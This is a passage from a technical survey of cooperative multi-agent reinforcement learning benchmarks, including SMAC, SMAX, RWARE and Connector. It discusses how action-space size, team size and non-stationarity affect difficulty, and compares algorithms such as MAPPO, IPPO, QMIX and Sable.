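| SMAC, 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 70 | 4,900 |
| SMAC, 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 12 | 249,000 |
| SMAC, corridor | 6 | 30 | 729 million |
| SMAC, MMM2 | 10 | 18 | 3.6 trillion |
| SMAC, bane_vs_bane | 24 | 30 | 3 × 10³⁵ |
| SMAC, 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 36 | 10⁴² |

The size of the joint action space, shown in the last column, is a poor guide to difficulty. In bane_vs_bane, Ellis and colleagues found that MAPPO did just as well when its agents saw only the timestep and their own label, so a fixed sequence of actions is enough to win. Agents restricted in the same way could not learn 5m_vs_6m, which has about 10³⁰ times fewer joint actions.

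The number of joint actions that matter is hard to compute for a real battle, but 27m_vs_30m gives a sense of how far it may fall below the total. Suppose that all the marines are alive and no enemy is within range. Each marine can then only stop or move in one of four directions, so there are 5²⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁸, joint actions. If the marines were also interchangeable, so that only the number taking each action mattered, there would be 31,465 cases. Marines in different places are not fully interchangeable, so 31,465 is an idealisation.

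### What makes a large action space manageable

The first step in that calculation uses an action mask, a list of the actions that an agent can take at the current timestep. The environment supplies the list, and the algorithm gives unlisted actions a probability of zero or ignores their Q-values. In SMAC, the mask rules out attacks on enemies that are out of range. According to *SMAClite* (2023), the game stops with an error if an agent picks an unavailable action, so algorithms have to use the mask.

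A mask removes impossible actions but leaves bad ones, and it helps less as the armies close in. With ten enemies in range of every marine, each marine has 15 available actions and the team has about 6 × 10³¹ joint actions, just when the choice of target matters most. The mask also reveals which enemies agents can hit, which is one reason Ellis and colleagues removed it in a harder version of their benchmark.

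With per-agent value estimates, VDN and QMIX need only 27 × 36 = 972 Q-values at each step of 27m_vs_30m, instead of one for each of the 10⁴² joint actions. Both methods have difficulty when the payoff of one agent's action depends strongly on what the others do, as in the climbing game. SMAC has a milder case, which Samvelyan and colleagues call overkill, where agents waste shots by doing more damage than they need to kill a unit. Suppose two marines face two enemies, each of which can be killed with one shot. The marines kill both if they choose different targets and only one if they choose the same target. If all four combinations of targets are equally common in the data, VDN estimates each at 1.5 kills, so it cannot distinguish the combinations that kill both enemies from those that kill one.

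Parameter sharing addresses a different cost. The shared network gets 27 times as much data per timestep from 27 marines as from one, and the number of weights does not grow with the team. The limit appears when agents in the same situation must act differently. Suppose that n agents have identical observations, no labels, and a task that exactly one of them should do. If the shared policy chooses that task with probability p, the chance of success is

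n p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is at most 50% for two agents and 39% for ten. Agent labels remove this ceiling. The network must then learn a separate behaviour for each role, and a role that only one agent fills gets only that agent's experience.

Parameter sharing can help even when a team's units differ. In the 2020 comparison, MAPPO won most of its battles on the MMM2 map with sharing and none without it, although the team there has one healer, two Marauders and seven Marines.

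Another approach is to choose the team's actions one agent at a time. Aso-Mollar and Onaindia (2025), in *An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems*, give the example of six agents with five actions each, which have 15,625 joint actions. Their "supervisor" assigns an action to each agent in turn, so it chooses among only five options at a time. However, it must keep track of the assignments so far, and by their formula each state of the environment becomes 19,531 states for the supervisor. They argue that this is worthwhile because neural networks generalise well across similar states but handle large action sets badly.

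Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Sable, an algorithm that picks agents' actions one after another, as the older Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) does. Both methods process all agents' observations together during execution as well as training. This avoids part of the Dec-POMDP problem, in which each agent has only its own observations, and gives them an advantage over MAPPO and IPPO in the comparisons below.

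### Bigger armies in StarCraft

SMACv2 has balanced battles with 5, 10 and 20 units per side, and unbalanced ones in which 10 agents face 11 enemies or 20 face 23. Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX, MAPPO, IPPO and QPLEX for ten million timesteps with three seeds and saw no real change in difficulty as the number of agents grew. Win rates were very low in the unbalanced battles, particularly with 20 agents against 23 enemies.

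In these results, difficulty does not follow the number of joint actions. Going from 5 against 5 to 20 against 20 raises that number from about 160,000 to 2 × 10²⁸. Adding an eleventh enemy to a ten-against-ten battle less than doubles it, yet lowers performance far more. However, the balanced maps add one enemy for every extra agent, so they show that larger battles are about as winnable as small ones, but not quite that larger teams are as easy to coordinate. Size also affected the algorithms differently. QPLEX fell behind QMIX especially on the maps with 20 units per side, and QMIX was far ahead of MAPPO when those units were Protoss.

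Mahjoub and colleagues got a different result in SMAX, which includes random battles in the style of SMACv2. They tuned each algorithm separately on every map and trained it for 20 million timesteps with ten seeds. The maximum return is 2, half for damage and half for winning.

| SMAX map | Joint actions | Sable | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 5 against 5 | 100,000 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.61 |
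| Random, 10 against 10 | 6 × 10¹¹ | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Random, 20 against 20 | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1.11 | 1.29 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Marines, 5 against 6 | 161,000 | 1.26 | 0.87 | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| Marines, 10 against 11 | 10¹² | 1.73 | 1.19 | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Marines, 27 against 30 | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 1.99 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 1.42 |

In SMAX's random battles, every algorithm did worse with 20 units than with 5. This contradicts the SMACv2 finding, but SMAX does not use the StarCraft engine, and a return that counts damage can fall for different reasons than a win rate. The effect of team size seems to depend on the simulator as well as the algorithm.

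With the marines, the scores of Sable and MAPPO rise sharply as the team grows, even though the number of joint actions grows exponentially. The likely reason is that the enemy's numerical advantage shrinks, from 20% when five marines face six to 11% when 27 face 30. A researcher who saw only these three maps might conclude that large teams are easier to train.

### When an extra agent helps and when it gets in the way

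In RWARE, one robot can complete a delivery alone, so each extra robot gives an untrained team another chance of finding its first reward. In LBF's cooperative variant, adding a third agent makes the reward almost 200 times rarer, because every item then requires that agent's help too. The same increase in joint actions can therefore make the reward easier or harder to find, depending on whether the task requires the extra agent.

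Mahjoub and colleagues vary both the number of robots and the number of open requests in the "large" warehouse. The scores are average deliveries per episode.

| Robots | Open requests | Joint actions | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 625 | 1.96 | 1.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 625 | 4.28 | 3.91 | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 4 | 390,625 | 6.76 | 5.11 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 8 | 8 | 390,625 | 9.06 | 11.26 | 5.84 | 3.18 |

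With RWARE's default of one request per robot, MAPPO made five times as many deliveries with eight robots as with four. But when the number of requests stayed at four, doubling the robots hardly changed MAPPO's and IPPO's scores, and all four algorithms made fewer deliveries per robot. So most of the apparent benefit of a larger team for MAPPO and IPPO came from having more requested shelves to find. Extra robots also cause congestion, and in this version of RWARE a collision ends the episode.

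Agents get in each other's way much more in Connector, a path-finding task on a grid. Each agent has to reach its own target and leaves a trail that no agent can cross. It earns a reward of 1 when it arrives and loses 0.03 on each step before that.

| Grid | Agents | Joint actions | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 125 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 7 × 7 | 5 | 3,125 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
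| 10 × 10 | 10 | 9.8 million | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 15 × 15 | 23 | 10¹⁶ | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Larger grids lower the best possible score because they require longer routes, and a ten-step route earns only 0.73. That could explain most of Sable's decline, but not MAPPO's fall from 0.83 to 0.18. Crowding cannot explain MAPPO's fall either, because the three larger grids all have about ten squares per agent.

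The number of joint actions is the same for all four algorithms, and Sable handles 10¹⁶ of them, so the number alone does not make the task hard. Sable and MAT both choose actions in turn, but MAT came last, so choosing in turn is not enough to solve the task. Sable also stores information from earlier observations, which MAT cannot do, and this may help agents plan around trails that have gone out of sight.

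### Hundreds and thousands of agents

It is hard to add agents to a standard environment without changing something else. Mahjoub and colleagues point out that in SMAX, MPE and Connector, each agent's observation gets longer as the team grows. In MaBrax, each agent has its own role in the robot's body, so there is no obvious way to add one. STAT, the task-allocation environment, is an exception.

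Mahjoub and colleagues adapted LBF for their own tests so that each agent's observation stayed the same size. They trained 32 agents on a 32 × 32 grid, 64 on a 45 × 45 grid and 128 on a 64 × 64 grid, with half as many food items as agents. A team of 128 has about 4 × 10⁹⁹ joint actions. But the larger scenarios mostly contain more copies of the same local problem, because every grid has about 32 squares per agent and at most four agents can lift an item together. A single lift therefore involves at most 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of actions.

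LBF became too slow beyond 128 agents, so they built a new environment, Neom, and tested up to 1,024. The agents have to form a repeating pattern, such as alternating ones and zeros, and share a reward based on the total distance between their current values and the target. With 1,024 agents, Sable got roughly 40–50% of them to the right value. IPPO did well at first and then deteriorated. MAT needed more than the graphics card's 80 GB of memory, so the test couldn't show whether it could have learned the task.

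The total distance in Neom is a sum with one term per agent, so an agent's best move is the same whatever the others do. Mahjoub and colleagues call Neom a difficult coordination challenge, but the difficulty is in assigning credit, because an agent cannot easily see the effect of its own move in the shared reward. If all the agents' contributions vary independently and by similar amounts, the combined contribution of the other 1,023 varies about 32 times as much as the agent's own. IPPO's failure may also partly reflect its settings, which the researchers reused from tasks with 16 agents because Neom was too slow for tuning at this scale.

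Mean-field methods go further by removing individual teammates from the calculation. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026) describes replacing a large population of weakly interacting agents with one representative agent that responds to the population's distribution. In this model, an agent deciding whether to enter a road needs to know what share of drivers are on it, but not which ones. The approximation generally improves as the population grows, because each individual has less influence.

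Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, used this idea to plan for up to 10,000 agents. In their theory, the number of representative agents needed grows roughly with the square root of the population. In their experiments with 10,000 agents, returns levelled off with 50 to 100 representative agents. At that scale, four methods without a comparable population model scored below 20%, where 0% is random play and 100% is the expert.

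Their tasks suit the approximation well:

- In the Ising model, each agent chooses −1 or +1 and earns reward for matching its neighbours.
- In Gaussian Squeeze, the shared reward depends only on the sum of all the agents' actions.
- In Battle, two armies fight on a grid, and the agents within each army are identical.

The theory assumes that all agents follow the same rules and affect one another only through the population's distribution. Li and colleagues leave dissimilar agents to future work. If one agent in 10,000 held the only key to a door, the population's average behaviour would be almost useless for predicting whether the door would open. Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) warn more generally in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a method that handles more agents may still need them to have similar roles, synchronise their actions or know statistics about the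 whole population.

The 10,000 agents also did not have to find good behaviour by trial and error, because the algorithms learned offline from stored episodes produced by trained agents, some of them at expert level. These experiments test whether a method can represent and reproduce coordinated behaviour in a huge team, but they do not test exploration, where a large joint action space is the greatest concern. The same applies to *Oryx* (Formanek and colleagues, 2025), which introduced new many-agent datasets and led on more than 80% of the 65 datasets in its tests.

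### Headline counts and small action sets

The Ising model is much easier to coordinate than its number of agents suggests. With 10,000 agents and two actions each, there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ joint actions, but each agent only has to match its neighbours, and the two best outcomes are for all agents to choose −1 or all to choose +1. A team of five marines that must divide its fire among six enemies has far fewer joint actions, but the outcome of the battle can depend on which marine shoots which enemy.

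Large individual action sets get much less attention than large teams. *Efficient Episodic Memory Utilization of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Na, Seo and Moon, 2024) lists action counts for eight SMAC maps, ranging from 11 to 30 per agent, and players in its football scenarios have 19 actions. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same eight maps. Neither list includes 2c_vs_64zg, which has 70 actions. Even that map poses an easier problem than choosing among 70 different tools, because 64 of its actions are attacks on units of the same type, and the mask hides those that are out of range.

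An environment with a small action set can still be hard. A robot in RWARE has only five actions, as many as an agent in Connector and fewer than one in LBF or SMAX. Yet *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes those three environments as considerably easier than RWARE, and gives this as the reason performance on them stops improving at much smaller model sizes.

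Small scenarios can, however, hide how badly an algorithm searches large action spaces. Three agents acting at random in Spread try any given joint action about once every 125 steps. An algorithm that learns a separate value for each of the 125 joint actions could do well there, but in 5m_vs_6m it would need about 249,000 values for every situation the team might face.

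## Independent against centralised training as a test of non-stationarity

Researchers can count the agents and actions in a scenario, but no scenario parameter specifies how much non-stationarity teammates' learning causes, so they usually infer it by comparing algorithms. Centralised critics have more information about what teammates are doing than independent learners. If non-stationarity is a serious obstacle, independent learners should therefore perform worse than centralised ones, and the gap should be larger where teammates affect one another more.

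The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that centralised training "resolves non-stationarity during training", while independent learning struggles in complex cooperative settings. Pritz and Leung also say that joint training addresses the problem, but note that it assumes access to information a real system may not have. If centralised training does address non-stationarity, the gap between MAPPO and IPPO in a scenario indicates how non-stationary that scenario is.

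### Independent PPO in StarCraft

Early evidence against this view came from SMAC. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) tested IPPO on 16 maps and compared it with published MAPPO results on five. The table gives median win rates (%) after ten million timesteps.

| Map | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 |
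| 6h_vs_8z | 60 | 9 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90 | 80 |
| 3m | 100 | 100 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 100 | 100 |

The MAPPO scores came from a different group's code, which could explain part of the gap. But when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave their own IPPO a critic that had access to the full state, it also did substantially worse on several hard maps. IPPO also generally beat IQL. Both are independent learners, so independence alone cannot explain IQL's weak results.

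*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2021) then reported strong results for PPO methods in MPE, SMAC, Google Research Football and Hanabi, with little tuning. It found that implementation details and hyperparameters were critical to the performance of these methods. MAPPO's result of zero in corridor is therefore more likely to be due to a poor implementation than to centralisation.

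Later scores don't consistently favour either independent or centralised training. In the SMAX results of Mahjoub and colleagues, IPPO and MAPPO were level in random battles with five units per side, and MAPPO was clearly ahead with 20, as the usual reasoning predicts for a larger team. But IPPO was ahead in all three marine battles. MAPPO's lead over IPPO therefore can't be a measure of non-stationarity, because non-stationarity can't be negative.

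### Small updates and fresh data

To find out why IPPO does so much better than older independent methods, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed the limits on its updates, which turns it into a form of independent actor-critic. This version performed poorly on all six maps they tried, and lowering its learning rate did not restore the performance. The limit on the policy's updates was essential, while a similar limit on the critic's updates helped only on some maps, such as corridor and MMM2.

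They suspect that the limit suppresses occasional disastrous updates, which would hurt the agent that makes them and abruptly change the environment for its teammates. However, they did not measure how much the agents' policies drifted, and the same limit helps agents that learn alone, so the experiment shows that the limit matters but not why.

The protection also weakens as the team grows. In their experiments, IPPO's band for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one ran from 0.8 to 1.2. The probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities, so with n agents its ratio can reach

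1.2ⁿ,

which is 1.44 for two agents, 4.3 for eight and about 137 for 27. To keep the joint ratio of eight agents below 1.2, each agent would have to stay below about 1.023. *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (2022) gives a formal version of this argument. It proves that the team's performance still improves if the agents' combined change stays within a limit, and it derives each agent's limit from the number of agents. Dividing up a joint limit is delicate, though. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) warns that simple ways of doing so can make the policies diverge considerably.

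IPPO also learns only from recent experience, whereas IQL reuses episodes from a replay buffer. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that earlier researchers had shortened the buffer or stopped using it because old episodes no longer reflected how teammates behaved. It proposes two alternatives. One gives less weight to old experience that the teammates' current policies would be unlikely to produce. The other gives the Q-network an input showing roughly when each episode took place, so it can learn different values for different stages of training. Both made replay work with independent Q-learning, so much of IQL's trouble must come from how it uses old data.

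Stale data seems to do less harm when the algorithm also stores teammates' actions. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX, despite its large replay buffer, generally did better than MAPPO on SMACv2 and needed less experience.

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) removed the large replay buffer from Q-learning and combined the resulting method with VDN. This version beat replay-based VDN in Overcooked, and both QMIX and MAPPO in SMAX. The two versions of VDN are equally centralised, so centralisation cannot explain the difference in their performance. But this is only indirect evidence about stale data, because the paper's aim was to save memory and time, and its method differs from ordinary Q-learning in more than the buffer.

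### A tabular test in predator-prey

With neural networks, a score can depend on the optimiser or the network's size as much as on the learning rule. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tabular learners, which store one value for every action in every state. Two predators chase two prey on a 5 × 5 or 8 × 8 grid with a few obstacles, and all four agents learn. A predator can capture a prey alone by reaching its square, and an episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. The six settings vary which side can move at double speed (predators, prey or neither) and whether stamina is limited.

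The study compares two methods and two variants that help to explain the results:

- In IQL, each agent has its own table for its own five actions and learns from its own reward.
- In central Q-learning (CQL), each team has one table for its 25 joint actions and learns from the team's summed reward. When choosing an action, each agent averages over everything its partner might do.
- "IQL with team reward" is IQL trained on the summed reward.
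- "Joint-execution CQL" uses the same table as CQL, but both agents carry out their part of the joint action with the highest value.

Atif and colleagues tested whether centralised learning improves coordination by training all four combinations of IQL and CQL predators and prey, with ten seeds and 200,000 episodes each. They fixed their predictions for the smaller grid in advance. The design is also relevant to non-stationarity because CQL's table has a separate entry for each of the partner's actions, so a change in the partner's policy does not distort the values as it does in IQL.

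CQL nevertheless did worse in both roles on both grids, and the difference was significant in 46 of 48 comparisons. CQL predators took up to 18.2 more steps to capture the prey, and CQL prey survived for up to 24.4 fewer steps. By the study's direct measures, CQL predators never coordinated more than IQL predators. When both teams used the same method at equal speed on the smaller grid, episodes lasted 7.6 steps longer with CQL. The shared reward accounted for 3.3 of these steps and the joint table for the other 4.3.

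A joint table is harder to fill because it has five times as many entries per state. All values start at zero and most rewards are negative, so untried actions look best. In 87–94% of state visits on the larger grid, the highest-valued action under CQL was an untried one, compared with 51–82% under IQL. On the smaller grid, the figure was at most 27% for either method.

This may also explain the mixed results of joint execution. It cut capture time from 40.8 to 23.7 steps on the smaller grid with faster prey and unlimited stamina, but on the larger grid it was 6–15% slower than ordinary CQL in every setting.

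Trained agents beat random ones in every setting, so they had all learned something. Training five times longer on the smaller grid roughly doubled the gap between the methods, so the gap was not simply due to CQL learning more slowly. But the main experiments gave agents extra reward for closing in on prey or moving away from predators. Without that reward, the gap at equal speed shrank to at most 1.4 steps.

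The code's default rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions mattered even more. The usual IQL code picks the first of these actions in the list, while the CQL code picks one at random. The table shows how many more steps capture took with CQL than with IQL on the larger grid when both teams broke ties the same way.

| Setting | Usual code | Both break ties at random |
|---|---|---|
| Equal speed | +5.5 | −5.6 |
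| Equal speed, limited stamina | +6.4 | −10.9 |
| Faster predators | +8.4 | +0.4 |
| Faster predators, limited stamina | +6.2 | −5.8 |
| Faster prey | +0.2 | −6.2 |
| Faster prey, limited stamina | +13.4 | −4.6 |

The first action in the list is a move to the right, so agents running the usual IQL code tend to move the same way without having learned to. Captures came sooner because centralisation hurt the prey more than the predators, which only the mixed pairings could show. The negative numbers are therefore not evidence that CQL hunts better.

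Atif and colleagues conclude that a tabular comparison is trustworthy only if it tests the trained agents against random opponents, reports how much of the state and action space the agents explored, and uses the same tie-breaking rule for all methods. The comparison on the larger grid passed the random-opponent test, but its ranking of the methods still depended on the tie-breaking rule.

The study covers only small grids with two agents per team, and the task never requires teamwork. IQL's agents also had individual rewards, whereas agents in a Dec-POMDP share one reward. CQL's losses show that the drawbacks of centralisation outweighed any benefit from steadier values, but that benefit could still have been large.

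### What else a centralised critic changes

The same problem arises with neural networks. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) proves that once the critics have fully learned the value of the current policies, centralised and independent critics push each agent's policy in the same direction on average, and the centralised critic's updates are at least as noisy as those of the independent critics.

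If an agent's partner in the climbing game acts at random, an independent critic values row 3 at −6.33 every time. A centralised critic receives the partner's action as input, so it values the row at 11, −30 or 0, which also average −6.33 but have a standard deviation of about 17. The agent learns to avoid row 3 with either critic, but with the centralised critic, individual updates often move it towards row 3.

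In practice, critics are always somewhat out of date because the policies keep changing. Lyu and colleagues note that this affects both centralised and decentralised critics, since both estimate the return of the team's current behaviour. They expect a centralised critic to keep up better, because its training targets do not vary with actions it cannot see. Centralisation therefore makes the critic more accurate but the policy updates noisier, and a difference in return shows only the net effect. Independent and centralised methods can score the same because non-stationarity is mild or because these two effects cancel out.

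In their experiments, centralised and independent critics performed similarly in most environments, including SMAC. An exception was Dec-Tiger, where two agents should listen for hints about which of two doors hides a tiger, then open the other door together. The reward is 20 for success and -100 for opening different doors. Agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and immediately opened an agreed door, and those with independent critics did better.

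In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target simultaneously, the centralised critic fell behind as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12. The number of learning teammates stayed the same, so it cannot have caused the change. Lyu and colleagues attribute the change to the greater variety of observations a teammate might have, which makes the centralised critic's updates noisier.

Both critics received the same type of input, histories of observations and actions. MAPPO's critic often receives the full state instead, which may include facts that no agent has observed. In SMAC, for example, the state includes enemies outside every agent's sight range. The extra information can help, but *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that state-based critics can also introduce bias.

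Credit assignment can also change the scores. In the predator-prey study, switching IQL from individual to team rewards shortened episodes by 4.9 to 10.9 steps in five of the six settings on the larger grid, and the agents learned independently under both reward schemes.

### Measuring drift directly

A more direct approach measures how much the agents' behaviour changes. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* defines a quantity called δ-stationarity for a sequence of policies. *LLM-Driven Stationarity-Aware Expert Demonstrations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Systems* (2025) derives a bound on how much one group's policy change can affect the other agents' returns. It uses a bound because measuring every agent's effect on every other agent soon takes too much computation as the team grows.

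Researchers can also look for influence between agents in records of their actions. Transfer entropy,

I(Xₜ₊₁ ; Yₜ | Xₜ),

measures how much agent Y's current action helps to predict agent X's next one, beyond what X's own current action reveals. To test whether a value is higher than chance would produce, one shuffles Y's actions many times and recalculates it.

*Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Papadopoulos and Psannis, 2026) applied this test to pairs of agents from separate training runs. These agents had never interacted, so any finding of influence was a false positive. A sound test would give false positives for about 5% of pairs. Over the whole of training, this test gave them for 100% of pairs in a public goods game, where agents decide whether to contribute to a common pot, and for 99.95% in a congestion game, where they race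 along a corridor.

The cause is a trend the agents share. Early in training they explore at random, so each contributes to the pot about half the time, but late in training each contributes in only about 1% of rounds. When one agent contributes, the round is therefore probably an early one, when the other agent was also more likely to contribute. Shuffling the actions across the whole run destroys this pattern, so the real sequence looks unusually informative by comparison. Giving each agent a different exploration schedule did not help.

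Papadopoulos and Psannis compared three remedies. The first drops the first 8,000 of 12,000 rounds, by which time exploration has stopped declining. The second keeps all the rounds but shuffles actions only within each of 32 short blocks of training time. The third also treats the block as known in the formula. The table shows the percentage of false positives.

| Remedy | Public goods, one learner | Public goods, four learners | Congestion, four learners |
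|---|---|---|---|
| Drop early training | 3.05 | 8.20 | 11.80 |
| Shuffle within blocks | 5.25 | 9.80 | 5.50 |
| Also condition on training time | 5.05 | 20.25 | 8.55 |

They recommend shuffling within blocks, although no remedy was adequate for the public goods game with four learners. When they made one agent copy another's previous action 4% of the time, shuffling within blocks detected 82.5% of these real links, compared with 58% for conditioning on training time and 48.5% for dropping early training. Block shuffling is less suitable for influence that builds up slowly, which it can mistake for the general trend.

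These false positives do not measure the effect of teammates' learning, because each learner in the first column had trained against an opponent that never changed. Even when exploration stayed constant throughout, 23.5% of pairs tested positive, and 44% did with neural-network learners, so a learner's own learning produces a trend.

After exploration had levelled off in the public goods game, a standard statistical test classed 95.7% of the action records as stationary with one learner and only 43.7% with four. The game and the exploration schedule were the same, so the additional learners kept changing one another's behaviour. The test does not show whether these changes lowered the learners' returns, and a game with two actions is much simpler than SMAC.

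### When the task itself changes

Non-stationarity can also come from the environment. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind, which a single agent can also face, from the kind that other learners cause. Most cooperative benchmarks contain only the second kind, because their rules and opponents stay the same throughout training.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, argue that fixed opponents make agents overfit. SMAC runs StarCraft's scripted AI at difficulty level 7 by default. They instead raised or lowered the level according to the team's results, and added a new method for assigning credit. With both changes, QMIX's win rate on 5m_vs_6m rose from 45–60% to 75–90%.

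The difficulty level probably makes no difference. *SMAClite* reports a test on three other SMAC maps in which agents acting at random earned identical rewards at every level. It concludes that the AI never gives the enemy units orders. They follow one command in the map file, to advance to a certain point and attack whatever they meet. If this also holds on 5m_vs_6m, the improvement must have come from something else, such as the new credit method.

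Other projects vary the opponents more clearly. SMAC-HARD lets outside programs control the enemy. *SLICR* (2026) uses it to train enemy teams with VDN and QMIX, then freezes them, so they do not learn during the match-up, and tests agents against strategies they have not met before. In *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025), the task itself changes while a team learns up to 100 tasks in sequence. Most earlier work on continual learning used between three and ten tasks, and the longer sequences reveal failures that short ones do not.

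Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried to detect such changes from a team's returns. Halfway through 40,000 episodes of a Speaker-Listener task, they changed either the landmarks' colours or which landmark earned the reward. Their detector smooths the returns, measures how sharply they are changing, and raises an alarm when recent values differ from earlier ones. It detected the new reward after 251 episodes on average, while a simpler detector that only smooths the returns took 104.

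The simpler detector's speed means little, however. It had already raised about 298 false alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or one every 67, so it would soon have raised another even if nothing had changed. The full detector had raised about 11, or one every 1,900 episodes, so its quick response is more convincing, although each result rests on only three runs. It can still raise false alarms because it cannot distinguish a change in the task from a shift in the team's returns that occurs because the agents are still learning.

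### What hides the difficulty and what exaggerates it

Scripted opponents hide non-stationarity by keeping a large part of each agent's environment fixed. In SMAC, the best move often depends on where the enemies are and whom they attack. If the enemies always follow the same script, an agent can learn much of what it needs whatever its teammates do.

Evaluation methods can hide non-stationarity too. Researchers usually freeze the policies during tests, so the policies don't change while the team is being scored. Papoudakis and colleagues also report the best result from 41 tests during training, so a team that stays at its peak gets the same score as one whose performance collapses soon afterwards. Reporting the final return as well would distinguish the two.

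A flat learning curve does not mean that behaviour has settled for good. Returns may level off because teams that train together have adapted to one another, and an unfamiliar partner would upset this balance. Atif and colleagues froze trained predators whose results had stopped changing and trained new prey against them. On the smaller grid with unlimited stamina, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey.

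Stale replay data exaggerates the difficulty of non-stationarity, especially when IQL represents independent learning in general. Comparing IQL with MAPPO changes the critic, the type of algorithm and the age of the data at once. In the 2020 comparison, IQL also had only a tenth of MAPPO's timesteps. Comparing IPPO with MAPPO is fairer, provided both are well tuned. A paper that used Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' version of IPPO without update limits as its independent baseline would find a large gap between independent and centralised training on maps where ordinary IPPO does well.

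A better test would keep the algorithm fixed and vary how fast the teammates learn. According to Jin and colleagues, Nekoei and colleagues had independent agents update their policies at different rates, which reduced non-stationarity and sped up convergence. If varying the rates hardly changes the returns in a scenario, teammates' learning is probably not what makes that scenario hard.

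## Testing which information trained agents need

Researchers can also study what makes a scenario hard by taking information away from the agents. If a team does just as well without some kind of information, the scenario does not test whether agents can use it. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the agents may have needed the information or training may have failed to find a solution that works without it.

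If nothing in a scenario is random, a team can win even without observations. If a battle always begins with the same units in the same places, and the enemy always answers the same moves in the same way, a sequence of actions that won once will win every time, so the agents only have to memorise it. Randomness makes memorisation less effective. If the enemy came from the left in half of the battles and from the right in the other half, and each direction called for a different response, agents replaying one sequence could win at most half of the time.

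### Open-loop play in StarCraft

Ellis and colleagues applied this reasoning to SMAC by training open-loop agents, which saw only the timestep and their own label. They compared these with agents that received the usual observations plus the timestep. They trained both kinds with MAPPO and QMIX, and both could use the full state during training.

Open-loop MAPPO agents did as well as normal ones on bane_vs_bane, 2s3z, 3s5z and 1c3s5z. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m they did much worse than normal agents but still had high win rates. Ellis and colleagues then tried open-loop QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. That left only four maps that neither algorithm could learn without observations: 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z and 5m_vs_6m.

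One algorithm's failure to learn without observations is weak evidence that a map requires them. On 2c_vs_64zg, open-loop MAPPO learned nothing but open-loop QMIX did well, so a good solution exists that doesn't require seeing the 64 enemies, and MAPPO failed to find it. The four remaining maps could also have such solutions.

The open-loop agents also kept SMAC's action mask, according to the paper's appendix. An agent could learn a fixed order of preference for a given timestep, such as "attack enemy 3, otherwise enemy 2, otherwise move right", and the mask would rule out attacks on enemies that were out of range. The experiment shows that agents can win many SMAC battles without seeing any unit's health or position, but it doesn't show that they can win without any feedback from the battle.

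### Predicting values with the features hidden

Ellis and colleagues also tested how much a trained team's Q-values depend on what is happening in the battle. They recorded thousands of battles played by trained QMIX teams and trained a second network to predict the team's Q-value at each step. In one version, the second network received all the observations and the state. In another, they replaced every feature with zero, so the network could only track how much time had passed.

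The table gives the typical prediction error as a percentage of the average Q-value, along with the results of the open-loop experiment.

| Map | Error with nothing hidden | Error with everything hidden | Could open-loop agents learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 3.6 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 8m_vs_9m | 3.6 | 6.1 | Yes |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 1.8 | 7.2 | With QMIX only |
| corridor | 3.7 | 7.8 | No |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 4.1 | 8.7 | No |
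| 6h_vs_8z | 5.2 | 12 | No |
| 5m_vs_6m | 14 | 21 | No |

Time alone predicts Q-values best on the maps where open-loop agents can learn, so the two experiments give the same order for these maps. But the errors are also small on some maps where open-loop play failed. In corridor, hiding the features raises the error only from 3.7% to 7.8%.

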